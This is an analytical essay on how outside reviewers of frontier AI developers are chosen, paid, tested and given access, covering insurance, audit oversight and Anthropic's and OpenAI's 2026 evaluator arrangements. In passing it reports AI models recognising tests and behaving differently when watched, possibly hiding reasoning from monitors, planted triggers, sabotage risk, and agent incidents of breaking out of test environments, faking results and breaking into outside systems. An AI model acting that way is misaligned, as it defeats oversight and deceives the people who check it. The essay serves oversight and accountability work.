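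Who chooses the reviewer can matter even when the reviewer isn't paid. Experts raised this concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, since Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it might also refuse to approve a researcher who was unusually tough in the last review.

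Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the reviewer's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" Brundage and colleagues consider payment by the auditee a serious enough risk to call for urgent work on alternatives. Until those exist, they want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to wait before taking jobs in the industry, and people leaving the industry to wait before becoming auditors. These rules impose little burden and are worth having, but disclosing a *V* of $6 million doesn't reduce it.

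### Let donors pay

METR has shown that donations can pay for a lot. In October 2024 it announced that the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative, had raised roughly $38 million for a joint programme with the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR's own work over the life of the programme, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR reported roughly $71 million in commitments.

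METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Tom's Guide reports that it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. AFP adds that METR accepts no money from the companies' executives either. Developers therefore can't threaten to cut METR's fee.

At the running example's price of $2 million per review, reviewing four developers every quarter would cost $32 million a year, so METR's $71 million would last a little over two years if it paid for nothing else. But METR also plans to spend the money on research into AI abilities and on investigating incidents. Donors can stop giving whenever they lose interest, and everyone else can keep free-riding on their donations.

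The more awkward difficulty is that METR needs to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* acknowledges that these companies have also given it compute credits. So *V* isn't zero for METR. It consists of future access, which METR's staff may value more than a consulting firm would value a fee.

Donors can also have ties to developers. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. An investor's donation gives less influence over a reviewer than the developer's own contract, since the donor would have to care enough about one verdict to withdraw support over it. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. Still, if a few wealthy people with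 interests in AI paid for most of the reviewing, outsiders would be right to ask who they were and how much they gave.

### A levy and a lottery

Developers could pay for reviews without choosing the reviewer. An agency would charge each developer a compulsory fee, pool the money, and assign a reviewer from an approved list. This is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat, and it would address both free-riding and *V*. Quarterly reviews of four developers would cost each of them $8 million a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic already expects to spend with Accenture's help.

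A government agency could hire reviewers with money from a fee on developers, like the one Trout (2024) proposes for insurance. Under his proposal, developers whose models used more than a certain amount of computing power in training would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the risk, which Trout suggests estimating from the computing power used. Part of the money would pay for safety research and for experts to model the risks.

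Developers should be able to object to a reviewer who owns shares in a rival, but they should have to prove it to somebody else. Suppose there are five qualified reviewers, each with a 20% chance of being drawn next by the agency, and the one drawn will earn $8 million. If developers can't object, a bad report leaves that chance unchanged and *V* is zero. If each developer can veto one name without giving a reason, a reviewer who writes a bad report can expect to lose that chance. *V* is then $1.6 million, and *L* has to be $8 million again when *q* is 20%.

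Few organisations can examine a frontier developer properly, perhaps fewer than five, and they aren't interchangeable. A fair lottery could assign a team of biologists to look for deceptive behaviour in a model, and their review would be useless. The agency would first have to match skills to questions and then draw lots among the qualified organisations. For some questions, only one would qualify. For now, having the agency assign reviewers would somewhat reduce the developer's influence, but the choice couldn't be very random.

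Companies would also start lobbying the agency instead of the reviewer. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings, in which a board would assign a rating agency to certain new securities. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the assignment system.

A voluntary pool would be easier to start. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic proposed pooled or state funding in a policy framework in June 2026. But if four companies each gave a quarter of the money, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after a bad report. That would be better than relying on a single client, but a pool needs contributions that companies can't withdraw because they dislike a report.

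Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would supervise reviewers rather than assign them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. That would raise *q*, since more people would be looking for false reports, and *L*, since an auditor could lose its business over one, but it wouldn't change *V*. Supervision and assignment would work well together, and Gujarat gives no reason to expect that either would be enough alone.

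### A public body

A state inspector doesn't depend on keeping clients. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, from aircraft safety to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. A public body is slow to expand, but that matters less if there are only a few companies to inspect.

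Most of this describes frontier AI quite well. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that require access to some or all of a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms would audit management and security and run tests that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A country as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for the job.

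They also argue that a private auditor appointed by a public body has to do good work to be chosen again, while one selected by the company has to be lenient. They admit that this is an ideal, because in practice many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting, which gives them conflicts of interest. The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. Governments may have taken over the most dangerous industries because public inspection works better there, or because voters demanded that somebody official be in charge.

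Bank supervision is a better test of whether public inspectors all behave alike. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that both gave the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules. The state supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no support for the theory that they went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them.

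A government institute could easily have the same weakness if it reviews a company that employs thousands of its country's citizens and that ministers regard as a national asset. It would gain nothing from the developer but still not want to hurt it. According to Infobae, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a bank can't choose or remove its examiner.

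### Insurers with their own capital at risk

Under all of these arrangements, a reviewer suffers for a mistake only if someone discovers it. An insurer loses money as soon as an accident happens, even if nobody finds out what its inspectors missed. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument for compulsory liability insurance. It criticizes plans for licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Under most of those plans, the developer would choose and pay its certifier. With compulsory insurance, the insurer would have to risk its own capital on its opinion of the developer.

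Whether this works depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. Suppose an insurer's inspectors find a fault that raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 2%. If the policy covers the whole loss, overlooking the fault costs the insurer $10 million a year on average, so it won't do that to keep a client worth $6 million. If the policy pays out at most $100 million, overlooking the fault costs only $1 million a year, and the insurer may well prefer to keep the client.

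Insurers can also capture benefits that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no reason to count the neighbours' benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers, or many of the businesses that use their models, would gain from a fix that spread from one to the others.

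So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and another insurer called the technology too much of a black box. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this mostly to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature. In that time insurers learned to price the risk, but they didn't learn to reduce it or build a way to verify what customers told them.

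That is a serious objection to relying on insurers as reviewers. An insurer that can't examine a model will have to hire someone who can, so compulsory insurance would settle who chooses and pays the reviewer but not who does the review. Still, having METR or a commercial firm answer to an insurer with $1 billion at risk would be better than having it answer to the developer.

No insurer can cover the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion in capital can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to treat a $1 trillion accident differently from a $10 billion one. For those risks, a developer's rivals might be better insurers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how AI companies could insure each other through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do. Each company would pay for the others' catastrophes, so it would have a reason to check their safety work, and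 its engineers would know where to look. But the companies would also see one another's secrets, and a mutual of four companies might find it cheaper to agree on low standards than to enforce high ones, particularly for harm it didn't cover.

Investors could provide the capital instead, through *catastrophe bonds*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how these would work for AI. Investors put their money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined kind of disaster happens, the investors lose the money and it goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Prospective buyers would want to know how likely the disaster was, and would have good reason to distrust a report from a reviewer the developer had picked.

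## How far can outsiders trust a clean report?

To a buyer of catastrophe bonds, a clean report on an AI developer could mean that the safety work is sound, that the reviewer searched properly but missed a fault, or that the reviewer barely looked. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the reviewer removes a reason to lie, but it may not give the reviewer a reason to work hard.

### How much a clean report changes the odds

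Suppose that 10% of developers' safety programmes are deficient. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the deficient programmes and wrongly faults 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programmes, 100 are deficient and 900 are sound. The reviewer gives clean reports to 40 of the deficient programmes and 855 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 895 clean reports are wrong. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

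(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a deficient programme from 10% to about 4.5%. Now suppose that half of all reviewers do nothing and report that everything is fine. If each kind of reviewer handles 1,000 programmes, the results are:

| Reviewers | Clean reports | Deficient programmes among them | Share deficient |
|---|---|---|---|
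| Careful | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Idle | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Both together | 1,895 | 140 | 7.4% |

A reader who can't tell careful reviewers from idle ones has to use the bottom row. Idle reviewers make clean reports less reliable but don't affect bad ones, because in this example they never write bad reports. Careful reviewers fault 60 deficient programmes and 45 sound ones, so a bad report is right 57% of the time however many idle reviewers there are. Outsiders who don't know how hard the reviewer worked can therefore learn more from a bad report than from a clean one, unless the reviewer gains from raising the alarm.

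The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of programmes are deficient, and nobody knows the true figure for AI developers. If half of all programmes were deficient, a clean report from a careful reviewer would still leave a 30% chance of a serious fault.

### Testing whether the reviewer looked

Repeating a whole safety review would reveal much less about the first reviewer's effort than repeating a chimney reading did in Gujarat. In the example, a careful second team would find fault with about 7.5% of the programmes that careful reviewers had cleared and 10.5% of those that idle reviewers had cleared. Telling the two kinds of reviewer apart reliably would take roughly 500 repeat reviews, and there are far fewer than 500 frontier developers.

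Checking whether the reviewer did particular tasks is more useful. An inspector can find out whether the reviewer opened the logs cited in the report, or rerun one of the tests and compare the results. A careful reviewer would nearly always pass such a check, while an idle one could pass only by having invented something convincing.

Another option is to plant known mistakes in the material under review and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose there are five, and a careful reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one. The chance of that reviewer missing all five is about 1%, while a reviewer who doesn't check will miss them all. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images.

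At an AI developer, a planted error might be a wrong total in a table or a day missing from a copy of the logs. The test should use a copy because nobody should weaken a real safeguard to test a reviewer. Somebody at the developer would have to help with the test, keep the error secret, and then tell the reviewer about it before the report came out. The test would measure only how well the reviewer finds the kinds of mistakes people think to plant.

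Accidental mistakes can serve a similar purpose. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reviewer who catches that has read the material closely. But one catch doesn't establish a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other mistakes there were to find.

A repeat review can show how much the original search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had wrongly left out, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents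 and no others as serious.

The four known incidents tested the last search, much as planted errors would. If it had missed one of them, its failure to find a fifth would have been very weak evidence that there wasn't one. But Anthropic ran all of these searches itself, and a search that finds familiar kinds of incidents may still miss an unfamiliar kind. The fourth incident came to light because the company had to give its records to someone else, a benefit of outside review that would not appear in a clean report.

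### Paying a monitor to look

Economists have long asked who should monitor the monitor. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that a monitor who keeps the profits needs no supervision, because he loses money when he slacks off. Unlike Diamond's banker, a safety reviewer doesn't keep the profits from the work being monitored.

David Rahman proposed a different answer in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), in effect a payment contract built around planted errors. An owner employs a worker and a monitor but can't see how hard either works. The monitor can either watch the worker, which takes effort, or rest and make up a report.

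Paying the monitor for accurate reports doesn't guarantee that he will look. If everyone expects the worker to work, the monitor can write "he worked" every day without looking, and he will be right. Once the monitor stops looking, the worker has no reason to work.

The owner in Rahman's model deals with this by telling the worker to shirk now and then, without letting the monitor know when. She can then compare each report with the right answer and pay the monitor for matching it. The worker loses nothing for shirking when she told him to.

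Suppose that looking properly costs a reviewer $100,000 and that the owner arranges a fault 5% of the time. The reward for reporting an arranged fault has to be at least $2 million, because a 5% chance of $2 million is worth $100,000 on average. The owner must also pay a little over $105,000 for each correct clean report. Otherwise the reviewer could do just as well by claiming a fault every time without looking. The owner pays about $200,000 per review on average, twice what looking costs the reviewer, and the difference is part of *D*.

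The reward must be larger when arranged faults are rarer, and at a rate of 1% it would be $10 million. Rahman calls this kind of result *virtual enforcement*. The owner can bring the rate of the behaviour she wants as close to 100% as she likes, but it can't reach 100% because the monitor needs some chance of finding a real lapse.

The contract fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction. The monitor could then collect $2 million without looking and share it with the worker. This is a serious weakness for AI reviews, because the people best placed to plant a fault are the developer's employees, who may be friendly with the reviewer.

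### Checking the bank only when it fails to pay

*Monitoring the Monitor* (1992), by Stefan Krasa and Anne Villamil, models savers who can pay to examine a bank's books, whereas savers in Diamond's model could only close the bank. The bank promises them a fixed sum, and they examine it only if it pays less, in which case they take what it has. The bank treats its borrowers the same way, so checking happens only after somebody has failed to pay in full.

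A larger bank costs more to examine because it has more loans. But its results are more predictable, and Krasa and Villamil show that the chance of having to examine it can fall much faster than the cost of examining it rises.

The two-loan bank in Diamond's example is too small to show this well, so imagine one bank with ten unrelated loans and another with fifty, where each loan has a 20% chance of going bad. If more than 40% of a bank's loans go bad, savers must examine the bank, which costs $200 for every loan it holds. The ten-loan bank has a 3.3% chance of needing a $2,000 examination, so the average cost is about $66. Examining the fifty-loan bank costs $10,000, but the chance of needing to is only 0.03%, so the average cost is about $3.

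This also means that not every monitor needs another monitor above it, because the savers can do the last check themselves and rarely have to.

AI safety reviewers never have to make a payment that would reveal a problem, so whoever supervises them would have to examine them at random or on a schedule rather than wait for a visible failure.

### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects financial auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and go through the working papers.

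In 46% of the audits the inspectors examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the audit firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. They also don't mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, since an auditor can approve correct accounts without having done enough work to know that they're correct.

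*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in America. Some foreign governments refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it couldn't. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refused entry may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised evidence from Gujarat.

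*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, compares companies before and after their auditors became subject to inspection. Share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported profits afterwards, which suggests that investors had more confidence in the numbers. This measures investors' trust, which could in principle be greater than the inspected auditors deserve.

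An inspection is a much weaker test if the auditor knows which audits will be inspected. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using confidential PCAOB lists of the audits due for inspection. Staff had revised the papers for those audits to improve them. A reviewer with only four AI developers as clients could make a good guess at which reviews would be inspected, even without a list. An inspector could still surprise it by choosing at random which test or safeguard to examine.

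### What a test of an AI model can establish

Even a hardworking reviewer may have a low catch rate because tests are limited and can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 10,000 test conversations, a reviewer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000. That could still mean about 3,000 failures in ten million real conversations. The estimate also applies only if the tests resemble what users do.

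Tests often don't resemble real use, and the model may notice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. OpenAI was studying its own models, but this result doesn't obviously flatter the company, since it casts doubt on its tests.

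The study also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. So the tests may be more useful for choosing between two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave. Such a comparison would help a business customer more than an insurer, who needs the actual probability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results are also less accurate when evaluators test several models working together instead of a single model, because more things can affect the outcome.

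Reviewers sometimes check very little because the developer gives them too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four and had to cover less. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Readers know that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation because it answered AEF-1's questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. A short evaluation can still find serious faults, but if it finds none, readers who know how short it was can give the clean report less weight. Someone who read only the developer's own summary might never learn how long the evaluation took.

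### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would tell readers how much an audit can support. They call the steps *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs. At the bottom, the auditor has to take much of what the company says on trust. Further up, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
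| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly how that system behaves |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks more broadly |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across systems and procedures | More than at AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception |
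| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, by methods designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. So for now, every clean report depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

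The scale would stop a company from presenting a quick look at one model as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change, so that a clean report on July's model would no longer count as one for November's.

An assurance level describes what an auditor could see and had to assume, not how hard the auditor worked. Suppose that better access raises a careful reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 90%, but half of all reviewers still do nothing. After a clean report, there is then a 5.9% chance that the programme is deficient. If every reviewer did careful work with the old catch rate of 60%, that chance would be 4.5%. Funders who pay for deeper access should therefore also pay for tests of reviewers' effort.

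### A verdict in three parts

A reviewer can also make a report more informative by giving separate verdicts on the evidence, the reasoning and the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did this for Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. For each important claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and left out nothing it could easily have added, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed the claim, given everything it knew from Anthropic's report and elsewhere.

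METR called the first two questions *adequacy of information* and *analytical rigor*. It rated each as "sufficient", "non-critical" if there was a significant problem that didn't affect the main conclusion, or "critical" if the problem was bad enough to make METR disagree. The third question was whether METR agreed.

Anthropic had described nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. METR agreed that each contributed little risk. It mostly agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but thought the model might do some simple harmful reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. This slightly lowered METR's confidence but didn't change its conclusion.

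There is also some evidence that METR put effort into its review. It asked Anthropic how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised concerns about the risk report as a whistleblower. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's objections by then.

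In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage but considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about rare ones.

In May, Anthropic's argument gave weaker support for its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't enough to show this. Besides its doubts about the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

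| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under review | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model |
| Information | Generally clear and reasonably complete | A significant problem with how Anthropic presented the survey |
| Reasoning | Mostly clear, with some significant issues | Significant problems, and inadequate support for the conclusion |
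| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with the help of other evidence |

If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. A single verdict would have misled some readers. If METR had said only "risk is very low", people deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next report wouldn't have learned that the argument in this one was weak. If it had said only "inadequate", it would have alarmed people who just wanted to know whether the model was dangerous.

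METR expected Anthropic to change its report, so it published an updated review alongside the original, but it recommended the original to readers. Keeping the original available is a sensible precaution. If only the latest review survived, a developer could fix the mistakes the reviewer had found, and outsiders would never learn how good the developer's work had been without the reviewer's help.

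The work behind a verdict can vary widely even when the same organisation reviews the same company, as the reviews from the autumn of 2026 show. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Their review is therefore best read as a check of Anthropic's argument, because a reviewer who sees only the report can't discover that a log is missing or that a monitor doesn't work.

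METR also had extensive non-public data for its November review of another section of the same report. At the same time, it published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

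So METR had much more evidence in November than in October, but outsiders had to take more of its reasoning on trust. Another expert might also have drawn different conclusions from the hidden evidence. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

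## What must the reviewer see and be free to publish?

Readers of METR's November study could see the gaps in the evidence but couldn't fill them. Developers can't safely publish all their records, so someone has to look at the private ones on the readers' behalf.

The risk of leaks gives the thousand parties a reason to share a reviewer besides saving money. Suppose each person with inside access has a 1% chance per year of leaking something serious, by accident or on purpose. If the developer lets in six reviewers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6%. If it lets in one person from each of the thousand parties, a leak is practically certain.

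But the developer decides what the six people see and whether they can come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration, told Reuters that this could give AI companies leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators have privileged access and "they know that it comes at a cost".

A developer can also weaken a review without pressuring the reviewer, by limiting what the reviewer sees. Suppose a safety programme has four parts, the reviewer can examine three, and a deficient programme has a fault in one part. The reviewer catches 80% of the faults in the parts it examines. If it picks the three parts at random, it catches 60% of deficient programmes, like the careful reviewer in the earlier example. If the developer knows where the fault is and leaves that part out, the reviewer catches nothing. If half of the developers with deficient programmes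 did this, the catch rate would fall to 30%. The chance that a programme is deficient after a clean report would then be about 7.6% instead of 4.5%, even though the reviewer had worked just as hard and reported honestly.

### Matching the access to the claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts.

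With *black-box* access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. It can also include *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal activity while it runs.

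Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, filters off | Topics covered in training, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
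| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Internal activity, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

These access levels are separate from the assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, which apply to a whole audit.

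The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that companies should give evaluators under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches what the code calls best practice and AL2 matches the state of the art. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies provide. They are also a little inconsistent about time, describing AL1 as too short for designing new tests and AL2 as longer, though both have the same 20-day minimum.

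Which access a reviewer needs depends on the claim under review:

| The developer's claim | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | The model as customers will get it, with its filters on |
| The model couldn't help much even without its safeguards | A version without refusal training, filters off, and preferably fine-tuning |
| The model isn't hiding an ability, and nobody has planted a trigger that makes it misbehave | Its internal activity |
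| The filters stop most attacks | The filters' responses, thresholds and known failures |
| Internal tests found nothing worse | Full test reports and transcripts |
| Staff follow the company's safety rules | Internal records and private conversations with staff |

More access of one kind can't always make up for missing access of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a planted trigger is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. A reviewer with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of test results. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had about a week.

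Deeper access carries risks. Someone who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they open. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 now. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

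The last claim in the table mostly falls outside their levels, because they were writing about tests of what a model can do. Investigators need different access after an accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

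### What evaluators asked for and what companies promised

In 2025 the usual terms were much weaker. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also wrote its own summary of their findings.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

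Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in the open letter on embedded evaluation. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, they asked for control of their own findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that their account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.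 OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The sources are anonymous and the companies dispute part of the story. But Reuters also saw a contract already in use with some evaluators. Its wording can stop them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which could amount to editorial control, depending on what the company can call confidential.

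### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
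| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio started in the lowest tier, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when neither side knows the other, but it means that a new evaluator writes its first report while hoping that the company it is reviewing will move it to a higher tier.

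METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Infobae. METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

Excluding architecture could matter more than it seems. METR's view that current models would struggle to defeat Anthropic's monitors relied on the models doing much of their hard thinking in writing. If a new design let a model do more of that thinking unseen, the six might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

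METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms still allow heavy redaction, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November study showed three weeks later. A ban on vetoes does more to protect the reviewer's conclusion than to ensure that readers can check it.

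Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks, with which Anthropic compares itself, get teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. Krell's company sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his point. Anthropic's last search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. At a minute per transcript and 40 hours a week each, six people would need more than 600 years to read them.

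Six reviewers can search the transcripts with software and choose what to read closely. Whether six are enough depends mostly on whether they can run their own searches, so unrestricted access to the records matters more than adding a few reviewers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as promising "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to what each evaluation needs. Each assessor has its own subject:

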